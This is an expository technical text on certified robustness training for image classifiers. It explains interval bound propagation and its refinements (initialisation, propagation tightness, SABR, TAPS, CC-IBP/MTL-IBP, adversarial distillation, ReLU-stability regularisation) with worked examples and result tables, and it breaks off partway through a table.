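Before 2021, interval training needed long schedules, with up to 3,200 passes through the data (epochs) on CIFAR-10. Shorter schedules often diverged or produced a useless network. Shi, Wang and colleagues traced this to two causes in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*.

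The first is that interval widths explode before training has even begun. Take a layer whose neurons each have $n$ inputs and whose random weights are equally likely to be positive or negative. The affine step multiplies the average width by $n\,\mathbb{E}|W|$, and the ReLU then halves it on average, so each layer multiplies the width by

$$\frac{n}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|W|.$$

Xavier initialisation, a common default, gives the weights of a neuron with $n$ inputs a typical size proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. This suits ordinary signals, whose positive and negative terms partly cancel, but interval widths grow by a factor of about $\sqrt n / 4$, which is 6 for 576 inputs and about 45 for 32,768. Raising ε slowly hides the problem by keeping the starting widths tiny until the weights have adapted.

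The second cause is the incentive to switch neurons off. An inactive ReLU has an output interval of width zero, so switching neurons off is the easiest way to tighten the bounds. Too many inactive neurons reduce what the network can represent and block the gradients that would reactivate them. Shorter schedules made this worse.

Shi and colleagues made three changes to training. Their initialisation draws weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n$, which makes the growth factor exactly 1. They also put batch normalisation after every affine layer, where earlier work had used it in only some layers or none. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each neuron's input using its mean and variance over the current batch, which keeps more intervals near zero, where a neuron can still become active. The third change adds two regularisers while ε rises. One penalises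 a layer whose average interval width exceeds twice the input's. The other penalises a layer in which active and inactive neurons contribute very unequally to the mean and variance of the interval centres. Both regularisers fall to zero as ε reaches its target, so training ends on the plain interval loss.

The table shows what each part contributed on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with 160 epochs and an average over five runs.

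| Batch normalisation | New initialisation | Regularisers | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | 30.6 |
| every layer | no | no | 33.0 |
| every layer | yes | no | 32.4 |
| every layer | no | yes | 33.7 |
| every layer | yes | yes | 34.4 |

Batch normalisation brought the largest gain. The initialisation helped only with the regularisers, probably because such small weights also shrink the ordinary signal, which matters while ε is still small. The best earlier result with the same kind of network was 33.4% after 2,000 epochs. Shi and colleagues estimate that training took about 58 hours on one graphics processor, compared with under three for theirs.

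### The puzzle of looser bounds

Interval bounds are the loosest in common use, so a tighter relaxation should train a better network. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They trained the same convolutional digit classifier at ε = 0.3 with each of five relaxations, and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured each relaxation's tightness separately, on an ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε.

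| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP, linear bounds throughout | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4 |
| Wong and Kolter's | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2 |

hBox tracks affine layers and stable ReLUs exactly and uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs. Intervals also gave the best results on CIFAR-10 and street-view house numbers. The only exception in the study was a fully connected classifier of clothing images, on which CROWN-IBP reached 41.1% and intervals reached 40.4%.

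Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one relaxation is always tighter than another, the best possible weights for the tighter one certify at least as many images as the best possible weights for the looser one. hBox is always tighter than intervals, yet it trained worse networks, so the problem must be in the gradient-based search for weights, not in tightness itself. They propose two properties of the loss that could hinder this search.

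One is continuity, meaning that the bound does not jump as the weights change. Consider the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$ with $x$ between −1 and 1 and a single weight $w$ between −1 and 1. The true minimum is 1 for every such $w$, and interval bounds give exactly 1. For $w \le 0$, CROWN's lower line has slope 0 and the bound is 1, but for $w > 0$ the line has slope 1 and the bound is $w$. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as $w$ rises past zero, and the gradient on either side does not reflect the drop. A large network can have such a jump at every unstable ReLU. The hBox bound jumps when a ReLU becomes stable, while interval bounds and those from Wong and Kolter's relaxation never jump.

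The other property is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound becomes as the first layer's weights move along a straight line. Interval bounds are piecewise linear along that line, because every step is linear or a ReLU. Wong and Kolter's bound contains the slopes $u/(u-l)$, which each layer multiplies and adds, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials. In the worst case, their degree can reach 60,000 in a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. High-degree ratios tend to have many local optima. In one example, gradient descent with Wong and Kolter's relaxation stopped at a poor local optimum, while intervals led to a better final value even though they were looser at every point along the line.

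This explanation fits the table, but others could too, because the table covers only five relaxations and two yes-or-no properties. Jovanović and colleagues repeated part of the study with other initialisations, learning rates and optimisers and reached the same conclusions. They also modified the relaxations to fix one property at a time, but none outperformed intervals, because fixing one property tended to damage another. Loosening the bounds did not help by itself. When they widened every ReLU's input interval by a fixed amount on each side, certified accuracy fell from 85.4% when the amount was 0.01 to 80.0% at 1 and 13.4% at 5.

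### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima are the obstacle, removing them should let tighter relaxations win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at the current weights θ with its average over random changes to them:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta' \sim \mathcal N(\theta,\, \sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta')\big].$$

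This average is provably continuous and differentiable everywhere, provided the original loss doesn't grow too fast. It also provably has shallower local optima than the original loss. In the one-weight example above, the sudden drop at $w = 0$ becomes a slope that gradient descent can follow.

For one small network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.000001 left a spurious minimum in CROWN's loss, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 flattened the loss so much that the real minimum disappeared too.

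No one can compute the average exactly, so Balauca and colleagues estimate it in two ways. The first method evaluates the loss at randomly perturbed weights, so it works even with relaxations that have no gradients. The second uses gradients and runs up to 40 times faster. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

| Relaxation | Ordinary gradients | Smoothed, without gradients | Smoothed, with gradients |
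|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 91.23 | 87.02 | 90.46 |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76 | 90.23 | 90.71 |
| CROWN | 90.04 | 91.53 | 91.88 |

With smoothing, tighter relaxations perform better. This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlation, because smoothing changes the shape of the loss but not the relaxations. However, smoothed CROWN beats plain intervals by only 0.65 percentage points and takes far more compute to train.

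### Propagation tightness

The difficulty of training with tighter bounds explains why they lose, but it does not explain how such loose bounds become good enough for certification. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, answer this with a ratio they call propagation tightness:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{width of the smallest interval that contains the output}}{\text{width of the IBP interval}}.$$

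At τ = 1, interval bounds lose no precision, and near 0 they are almost useless. Multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same number scales both widths by the same factor and doesn't change τ, so τ distinguishes tight bounds from bounds that are narrow only because the weights are small.

For two affine layers without ReLUs, the exact output width is computed from $|W_2 W_1|$ and the interval width from $|W_2||W_1|$. Each entry of $W_2 W_1$ sums the products of weights along the paths from one input to one output, with one path through each hidden neuron. The two widths are equal exactly when, for every input and output, no two of these products have opposite signs.

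In the stable variant of the two-neuron network, whose ReLUs are always active, both paths from $x_1$ to the margin have weight −1. The two paths from $x_2$ have weights −1 and +1, which cancel in the real network but not in the interval calculation. The exact half-width is 2 and the interval half-width is 4, so τ = 0.5. Without the $x_2$ weights, τ would be 1.

This sign condition is very restrictive. If the product $W_2 W_1$ is $d \times d$ and none of the matrices contains a zero, τ = 1 leaves only $2d - 1$ of the product's $d^2$ signs free. For $d = 10$, that is 19 out of 100. Mao and colleagues see this as a reason interval training reduces accuracy.

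Random networks are far from meeting the condition. For two layers with $n$ hidden neurons and normally distributed weights, the ratio of the expected widths is about $\sqrt{\pi/(2n)}$, or 0.056 for 500 neurons, and it shrinks exponentially as layers are added. The initialisation of Shi and colleagues keeps the widths steady but does not change this ratio, because it only rescales the weights.

Training has to raise τ. Mao and colleagues prove that a small gradient step does not reduce τ if it reduces the extra loss caused by the perturbation (the interval loss minus the ordinary loss). The theorem covers only affine layers and assumes, among other things, that τ is the same for every input and output and that changing the weights affects the interval widths proportionally much more than the exact ones. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether real networks behave this way.

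The same mechanism affects recurrent networks, which apply a similar step repeatedly as they read a sequence. Xie and Alanwar give an example with two state variables in which each step shrinks the true effect of a perturbation to about 85% of its size, while interval arithmetic multiplies the bound on that effect by 1.2. The bounds therefore diverge even though the true effect dies out. If the step multiplies each state variable by a fixed non-negative number, as in some recent sequence models, intervals lose no precision from one step to the next.

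### Tightness across ε, depth and width

For a ReLU network, Mao and colleagues calculate τ locally by deleting the neurons that are inactive at a given image and treating the rest as affine. They compared this approximation with exact values from a MIP solver on a small digit classifier trained at ε = 0.05. The average error was at most 0.5% for ε up to 0.05, and 2.2% at ε = 0.1.

The table compares training methods on CIFAR-10 with a four-layer convolutional network.

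| Training | ε | τ | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2 | not given |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3 | not given |
| Interval | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| Interval | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

Interval training raises the tightness τ by two to three orders of magnitude compared with adversarial training, and a larger ε brings it closer to 1. High tightness is not always necessary, because a stronger verifier can certify networks that interval bounds cannot. COLT, which trains layer by layer without interval bounds, reached 60.7% certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 with τ of only 0.009, outperforming interval training. At ε = 8/255, interval training did better, with 31.0% against 26.7% for COLT.

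Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, and the share of training images that intervals could certify peaked at seven layers. Widening a seven-layer network kept raising that share, though by less each time, while τ gradually fell. In a fully connected digit classifier with six hidden layers, going from 100 to 400 neurons per layer raised certified accuracy at ε = 0.1 from 67.7% to 79.9%, while τ fell from 0.871 to 0.803. For convolutional networks, the gains from widening were mostly a fraction of a percentage point, and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 doubling the width slightly lowered certified accuracy.

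Widening a network probably requires less extra regularisation than deepening it, since τ at initialisation falls only with the square root of the width. Larger networks take a MIP solver longer to verify, so the architecture that suits interval training is not the quickest to verify exactly.

### The trained network that a MIP solver receives

If a fraction $q$ of the total path weight has the minority sign, the definition of τ gives $\tau = 1 - 2q$. About 1% of the path weight therefore has the minority sign at τ = 0.977, and about 10% at τ = 0.803. In the adversarially trained networks, the two signs are almost evenly balanced. These shares concern the signs of whole paths, so an interval-trained network can still contain many negative weights.

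There is less evidence on the size of the weights. Gowal and colleagues found that the first-layer filters of interval-trained networks were far sparser than those of ordinary networks, although Wong and Kolter's method produced even sparser filters. Gowal and colleagues show pictures of the filters but do not count the zeros. The L1-like pressure in the two-neuron example would produce sparse filters.

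The shares of inactive and unstable ReLUs are better documented. Shi and colleagues counted them in seven-layer CIFAR-10 networks trained at ε = 8/255, with and without the two parts of batch normalisation. The unstable share in the table is the remainder after subtracting the active and inactive shares.

| Batch normalisation | Active (%) | Inactive (%) | Unstable (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
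| none | 7.4 | 90.6 | 2.1 | 30.1 |
| shift only | 13.5 | 84.7 | 1.8 | 31.9 |
| rescaling only | 16.9 | 80.4 | 2.7 | 32.2 |
| both | 21.3 | 75.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 |

Mao and colleagues cite an even lower unstable share, about 1%, for the networks and perturbation sizes usual in this field. The more accurate classifier in the table has three times as many active neurons but hardly more unstable ones, so its MIP encoding should require few extra binary variables. Each active neuron still adds a linear equation, whereas an inactive one drops out of the problem along with its outgoing weights. Batch normalisation adds nothing to the problem, because after training it is a fixed affine step that merges into the neighbouring layer.

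A seven-layer network of this kind has about 230,000 hidden neurons, and 2.8% of them is roughly 6,400, too many for any solver to check every combination of ReLU signs. Exact verification is therefore feasible only if the relaxation settles most images early in the search, and the high values of τ suggest that it often does.

Interval bounds leave more images for the exact solver to certify when ε is small. On CIFAR-10, an exact solver with a time limit raised the certified accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' network over intervals alone by only 0.5 percentage points at ε = 8/255, but by 5.9 points at ε = 2/255. Mao and colleagues measured a τ of 0.977 at the larger ε and 0.803 at the smaller. Their measurements come from other networks and so are only suggestive, but they are consistent with training pushing less strongly towards tight bounds at small ε.

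## Training losses that combine attacks with interval bounds

Interval training can lower a network's standard accuracy, while adversarial training can leave a network too hard to verify. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, a seven-layer network trained with Shi and colleagues' interval method reached 66.84% standard accuracy and 52.85% certified accuracy. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained the same kind of network adversarially. It reached 88.67% standard accuracy and 72.41% empirical accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, but their verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The leading certified training methods now combine an attack with interval bounds in one loss.

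### Too much pressure and too little

The interval bound on a margin is the interval's centre minus its half-width, which is $0.5 - 2 = -1.5$ in the two-neuron network. Training can lower the interval loss by raising the centre or narrowing the interval. In *Certified Training*, Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) call the centre the accuracy term and the half-width the robustness term. They argue that the two generally conflict, because a robust network must ignore fine detail in its input. In this literature, over-regularisation means giving up accuracy to remove errors that exist only in the bound.

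Two of their measurements at ε = 2/255 support this account. The gradients of the interval loss and the ordinary loss had a cosine similarity of only 0.56, so the two losses often pull the weights in different directions. Recomputing the loss of an interval-trained network with DeepPoly, a verifier that uses linear bounds like CROWN's, did not lower it at all, because training had left nothing for a tighter bound to improve.

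Adversarial training evaluates the network only at individual points, so its loss has no term for the half-width of the intervals and does not directly discourage unstable ReLUs. Müller and colleagues used interval bounds over the whole ball and found that 65.5% of the ReLUs were unstable in an adversarially trained network, compared with 1.18% in an interval-trained one. The interval-trained network also had fewer active ReLUs at an ordinary input (26.2% against 36.5%).

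### SABR: intervals on a small box

Müller and colleagues' own method, SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions), computes interval bounds over a small part of the ball, placed where an attack has found a high loss. For each training image $x$, it does the following:

1. Run a PGD attack in the ε-ball and keep the point with the highest loss.
2. Set the radius of the small box to $\tau = \lambda\epsilon$, where λ lies between 0 and 1.
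3. Centre the box on the attack point, or on the nearest point that keeps the box inside the ball.
4. Propagate intervals from this box and compute the loss at the resulting margin bounds.

The method is interval training when λ = 1 and becomes adversarial training as λ approaches 0. For CIFAR-10, Müller and colleagues used λ = 0.1 at ε = 2/255 and λ = 0.7 at ε = 8/255.

In the two-neuron network, an attack that finds the true minimum stops at a point such as (1, 0), where the margin is 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the box has its centre at (0.9, 0), so $x_1$ lies in $[0.8, 1]$ and $x_2$ in $[-0.1, 0.1]$. Both hidden neurons receive inputs in $[0.7, 1.1]$, and the margin is at least $2.5 - 1.1 - 1.1 = 0.3$. The loss is 0.554, compared with a true worst-case loss of 0.474 and an interval loss of 1.701. Both ReLUs are stable inside the small box but unstable over the whole ball, so the loss does not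 penalise an instability that the verifier will later have to handle.

Shrinking the box usually narrows the output interval more than proportionally. Most ReLUs in a trained network are inactive, and they stay inactive over a tiny box, so their output intervals have zero width. A ReLU layer therefore multiplies the average width of a tiny box by the share of active ReLUs, which is about 0.26 in the interval-trained network. For a very large box, nearly every ReLU is unstable and the factor approaches 0.5. Müller and colleagues prove that the average width grows faster than linearly with box size whenever inputs to the ReLUs are more often negative than positive, and the effect compounds over the layers.

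Certified accuracy depends strongly on where the box is placed. In an ablation on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255, with λ = 0.05, boxes around points found by PGD gave 61.0% certified accuracy. Boxes of the same size gave 27.4% when centred on the original image and 28.3% when placed randomly. Using a weak one-step attack instead of PGD gave 58.2%.

In the network trained with SABR, 3.67% of ReLUs were unstable, three times as many as in the interval-trained network but far fewer than in the adversarially trained one. At an ordinary input, 35.9% of the SABR network's ReLUs were active, almost as many as in the adversarially trained network.

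### TAPS: intervals first, then an attack

*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAPS, a method that splits the network into two parts. TAPS propagates intervals over the full ε-ball through the first part, which gives a box containing every value the neurons at the split can take. It then runs PGD inside that box to estimate the worst-case loss, using only the remaining layers. The intervals make this estimate too high and the attack makes it too low, so the two errors partly cancel.

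The attack helps because it runs the later layers on actual points, so opposing terms in those layers cancel as they do in the real network. But it cannot correct errors that the interval bounds introduce before the split. If the two-neuron network is split after its hidden layer, the box allows both neurons to output 2. An attack finds that corner and returns a margin of −1.5, the same as interval bounds alone, although no real input produces that corner.

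Training the first layers requires a gradient through the attack. For each neuron at the split, the attack returns a value $\hat z$ somewhere between the interval's ends $\underline z$ and $\overline z$, and the gradient has to say how $\hat z$ would move if an end moved. TAPS uses an invented rule for this, the "gradient connector". For the lower end it is

$$\frac{\partial \hat z}{\partial \underline z} = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{\hat z - \underline z}{c\,(\overline z - \underline z)}\Big),$$

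with $c = 0.5$ by default, and the rule for the upper end mirrors it. If the interval is $[0, 2]$ and the attack stops at 0.5, the lower end receives half the gradient and the upper end none. The simpler rule of passing a gradient only when the attack stops exactly at an end would leave most neurons without one.

TAPS also runs a separate attack for every wrong class, because the network may correctly classify the point that maximises the total loss but misclassify another point in the box. The final training loss is the product of the TAPS loss and the interval loss. Mao and colleagues intend the interval factor for images that are easy to certify and the TAPS factor for harder ones.

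On a small three-layer network, SABR estimated the worst-case loss with one sixth the mean error of interval bounds, and TAPS reduced that error by another factor of five. STAPS, a variant of TAPS, starts from SABR's small box instead of the whole perturbation ball.

### CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, suspected that the details of these constructions mattered less than having a single parameter that moves the loss from one extreme to the other. They call a family of losses "expressive" if it equals the attack loss at α = 0 and the interval loss at α = 1, and rises continuously between them. SABR is expressive, with λ as the parameter. They added three much simpler families:

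- CC-IBP (for "convex combination") averages the margins and then computes the loss: $L\big((1-\alpha)\,m(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\,\underline m\big)$.
- MTL-IBP (for "multi-task learning") averages the two losses: $(1-\alpha)\,L(m(x_{\text{adv}})) + \alpha\,L(\underline m)$.
- Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses, which gives $L(m(x_{\text{adv}}))^{1-\alpha}\,L(\underline m)^{\alpha}$.

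In the two-neuron network, the attack margin is 0.5, with a loss of 0.474, and the interval bound on the margin is −1.5, with a loss of 1.701. With α = 0.5, MTL-IBP averages the two losses to get $(0.474 + 1.701)/2 = 1.088$. CC-IBP averages the margins instead, which gives −0.5 and a loss of $\log(1 + e^{0.5}) = 0.974$. The CC-IBP loss can never exceed the MTL-IBP loss at the same α, because cross-entropy is convex. Exp-IBP gives a loss of $\sqrt{0.474 \times 1.701} = 0.898$.

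The losses differ more in their gradients than in their values. The last two columns show how fast each loss falls as one of the two margins rises.

| Loss (α = 0.5) | Value | Per unit of attack margin | Per unit of interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 0.474 | 0.378 | 0 |
| Exp-IBP | 0.898 | 0.358 | 0.216 |
| CC-IBP | 0.974 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.088 | 0.189 | 0.409 |
| Intervals only | 1.701 | 0 | 0.818 |

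At the same α, the interval bound influences training most in MTL-IBP and least in Exp-IBP. This fits the α values De Palma and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, which were 0.004 for MTL-IBP, 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP. At ε = 8/255, they used 0.5 for all three.

(SABR with λ = 0.5 also gives 0.974 here. Its bound on this network is $0.5 - 2\lambda$, which matches CC-IBP's averaged margin at every setting, but this is a coincidence of the example.)

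### Which losses are still upper bounds

Only pure interval training, at α = 1 or λ = 1, guarantees an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The SABR, CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP losses are never below the loss at the attack point, so they would be upper bounds if the attack always found the worst input in the ball. But if a weak attack on the two-neuron network stops at (0.5, 0), where the margin is 1.5, the losses at α = 0.01 are 0.207 for CC-IBP and 0.216 for MTL-IBP. Both are less than half the true worst-case loss of 0.474.

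TAPS could also underestimate the worst-case loss if its attack missed the worst point in the box. Even if the attack found that point, the final loss would not be an upper bound, because it is the product of two losses, which is smaller than either when both are below 1.

Losing the guarantee during training means that a low training loss is no longer evidence that the network is robust. It does not weaken any later proof, because the verifier computes its own bounds on the finished network.

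The simple combinations did as well as the elaborate ones. The table gives standard and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, as first published. A branch-and-bound verifier computed the certified accuracy of every method except plain intervals.

| Method | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 66.84 | 52.85 | 48.94 | 34.97 |
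| SABR | 79.24 | 62.84 | 52.38 | 35.13 |
| STAPS | 79.76 | 62.98 | 52.82 | 34.65 |
| CC-IBP | 80.09 | 63.78 | 53.71 | 35.27 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11 | 63.24 | 53.35 | 35.44 |

At ε = 2/255, all four combined methods improve on plain interval training by at least 12 percentage points in standard accuracy and about 10 in certified accuracy. At ε = 8/255, the gain in certified accuracy is under half a point, and STAPS does slightly worse than plain interval training. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, because De Palma and colleagues tuned their settings directly on the test images, which they say is common in this field.

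The attack matters much more at the smaller ε. When De Palma and colleagues replaced the attack point with the unperturbed image and raised α to compensate, CC-IBP's certified accuracy fell from 63.78% to 38.80% at ε = 2/255, but by only about two percentage points at ε = 8/255.

These results also cast doubt on the usual explanation that the methods work because they estimate the worst-case loss accurately, which was the aim of both Müller and colleagues and Mao and colleagues. De Palma and colleagues estimated that loss on held-out images by running branch and bound for 15 seconds per wrong class, and compared it with the training losses. At ε = 2/255, CC-IBP's estimate was most accurate with α = 0.003, and a network trained with that value reached 81.93% standard and 61.12% certified accuracy. Training with α = 0.01, which overestimated the loss, gave 79.95% and 63.70%, a higher sum. SABR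 showed the same pattern. A moderate overestimate may help because it makes the network easier to verify.

### What intervals prove and what branch and bound proves

A small α leaves the interval bound loose. With α = 0.01, CC-IBP gives the two-neuron network a loss of 0.482, barely above the true worst-case loss of 0.474, so training is unlikely to change the network much. Interval bounds cannot certify this network, and a MIP solver needs five branch-and-bound nodes to verify it. Combined losses allow many such networks that interval training would change.

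De Palma and colleagues certified their CC-IBP networks in three ways: with intervals, with the better of intervals and a single CROWN pass, and with branch and bound for up to 1,800 seconds per image. The table gives certified accuracy in percent. ImageNet64 is the 1,000-class ImageNet collection with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Dataset and ε | α | Intervals | Intervals or CROWN | Branch and bound |
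|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.1 | 94.30 | 96.37 | 98.43 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.3 | 92.22 | 92.22 | 93.46 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 52.37 | 63.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 34.02 | 34.02 | 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 23.58 | 26.39 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 10.64 | 11.87 |

Interval bounds certify most of the inputs that branch and bound can when α is at least 0.1, but almost none when α is 0.05 or less, even though they were part of the training loss. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, interval bounds alone would certify no test images for a network with 63.78% certified accuracy. A single CROWN pass misses 11.41% of the test images, which need tighter bounds or branching, compared with only 1.25% at ε = 8/255.

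Müller and colleagues saw the same divergence when they varied λ. At λ = 1, all their verifiers certified about the same share of images. As λ fell, the share certified by intervals dropped quickly. The share certified by MN-BaB, the branch-and-bound verifier with multi-neuron constraints, first rose because the networks became more accurate, then fell once training no longer made them regular enough to verify. DeepPoly's share fell less than that of intervals, but it did not rise as the networks became more accurate. Müller and colleagues suggest that the extra accuracy depends on interactions between neurons that only MN-BaB captures.

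At ε = 8/255, MN-BaB certified 35.30% of test images on an interval-trained network, and attacks failed on 35.43%, so 0.13% remained undecided. For SABR's network at ε = 2/255, the figures were 62.57% and 65.76%, which left 3.19% undecided. The combined losses thus leave more images for an exact solver to decide, on networks with more unstable ReLUs, and the solver runs out of time on some of them.

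### Adversarial distillation

In June 2026, Melis and colleagues replaced the attack term with guidance from a second network. Their method, AD-CERT, first trains a "teacher" adversarially and freezes it. A "student" with the same architecture then learns from the loss

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t(x)\,\|\,P_s(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha\,L(\underline m).$$

$P_t$ and $P_s$ are the teacher's and the student's class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The first term penalizes differences between the student's output on the attacked image and the teacher's output on the clean one. PGD computes the attack against the student. The second term is the ordinary interval loss, which does not involve the teacher.

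Melis and colleagues show that the first term has the same gradient as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label. In ordinary adversarial training a larger margin always lowers the loss, but here the best margin is finite and equals the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probabilities for two classes. If the teacher assigns 90% probability to one class and 10% to another, the best margin is $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, and a larger one raises the loss. For the same reason, the term isn't a true lower bound on the worst-case loss, and Melis and colleagues call it a surrogate.

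The table compares AD-CERT with MTL-IBP and CC-DIST, an earlier distillation method that trains the student to match the teacher's internal features. Each cell gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy, both in percent.

| Dataset and ε | MTL-IBP | CC-DIST | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 81.55 / 64.60 | 79.21 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
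| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 43.78 / 27.88 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in each row, by 0.3 to 0.5 points, while CC-DIST has higher standard accuracy. When Melis and colleagues trained both with the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT's lead in certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 widened to 5.4 points (65.20% against 59.80%). However, they had chosen those settings for AD-CERT, and they acknowledge that more tuning might help CC-DIST.

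Comparing the student with its teacher shows more directly how much accuracy is lost in exchange for certifiability. At ε = 2/255, the student's standard accuracy was 9.46 points lower than the teacher's and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.02 points lower, but its certified accuracy was 65.08%, compared with approximately zero for the teacher. At ε = 8/255, the student's standard accuracy was 19.86 points lower.

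Training the student on attacked images transfers the teacher's robustness. Without the interval term, a student that matched the teacher on attacked images reached 73.62% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 2/255, slightly above the teacher, while one that matched it only on clean images reached 30.72%.

### Certified training as a defence against attacks

Networks with certified training are usually less robust to attacks than the best adversarially trained networks. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) tested whether certified training losses could improve accuracy under attack when tuned for that purpose.

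A single-step gradient attack takes much less compute than PGD, but training on it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to PGD while still resisting the one-step attack. On CIFAR-10, adding an interval term to the loss prevented this at ε = 8/255 and even at ε = 24/255, where one-step training alone had failed by the third epoch.

They also proposed ForwAbs, a penalty that takes less computation. It passes interval widths through the absolute weights and leaves out the ReLUs. In the two-neuron network, each hidden neuron's input has a width of 4, so ForwAbs gives the margin a width of 8, whereas interval arithmetic gives 4. ForwAbs overestimates the width, but it needs only one extra forward pass and also prevented the failure. A strong L1 penalty did not reduce the interval loss to a comparable level.

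With a long training schedule and a seven-layer network, pure interval training outperformed adversarial training with ten PGD steps at large ε. The table gives percent accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 29.43 | 21.72 | 16.73 | 3.78 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14 | 21.13 | 15.14 | 6.15 |
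| One-step attack | 37.76 | 7.13 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

At ε = 24/255 on CIFAR-10, interval bounds alone certified 16.56% of images on the interval-trained network, nearly all of the 16.73% that withstood the attacks, and none on the PGD-trained network. The interval-trained network was both easier to verify and more robust at this ε. Its advantage at 16/255 is within the variation between runs, and PGD training was clearly better at 8/255 and on CIFAR-100. Depth also limits interval training. In an 18-layer residual network, the interval loss before training was more than $10^{10}$ times larger than in the seven-layer network, and pure interval training was not usable with the short schedules common for such networks.

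## Sparsity and ReLU-stability regularisation

Combined losses still leave some images for an exact solver. Another approach uses adversarial training for robustness and penalises the properties that slow the solver down. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) call this "co-design" in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* and aim for sparse weights and stable ReLUs. Their loss contains no bound on the network's output, so the verifier has to produce every proof after training.

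### L1 regularisation and two kinds of pruning

The gradient of the L1 penalty on a weight $w$ has the same size however small $w$ is, so training keeps shrinking the weight towards zero unless that would raise the classification loss by more than it lowers the penalty. Gradient steps rarely land on exactly zero, so many weights end up tiny but nonzero. Small-weight pruning then sets these to zero. Xiao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.001.

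ReLU pruning removes nonlinearities instead of weights. Xiao and colleagues replace a ReLU with the zero function if fewer than 10% of training images activate it, and with the identity function if more than 90% do. The neuron then needs no binary variable for any image, whatever its bounds. The replacement changes the network slightly, so the proofs apply only to the pruned network.

Each zero weight removes a term from a neuron's equation, which makes every linear program faster to solve. Smaller weights also narrow the intervals of the neurons' inputs, which tightens the triangle relaxations and stabilises more ReLUs. Pruning small weights should mostly speed up the linear programs, since the removed weights added little width to the intervals. L1 regularisation also shrinks large weights, so it should bring both benefits.

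Adversarial training already encourages sparse weights. In a purely linear network, a perturbation of size ε can change an output by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, so training against the worst perturbation penalises that sum. Xiao and colleagues found that this effect was far too weak to make exact verification practical.

### What each step achieved on MNIST

They tested this on a small digit classifier with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 neurons, trained adversarially at ε = 0.1. They verified it using the MIP encoding of Tjeng and colleagues, which they solved with Gurobi on eight processor cores with a limit of 120 seconds per image. Each row of the table adds one technique to the row above. "Build" is the mean time to compute the bounds and set up the problem, and "search" is the mean time to solve it.

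| Training | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Unstable ReLUs | Build (s) | Search (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 99.17 | 19.00 | 1,518 | 650.93 | 2,970.43 |
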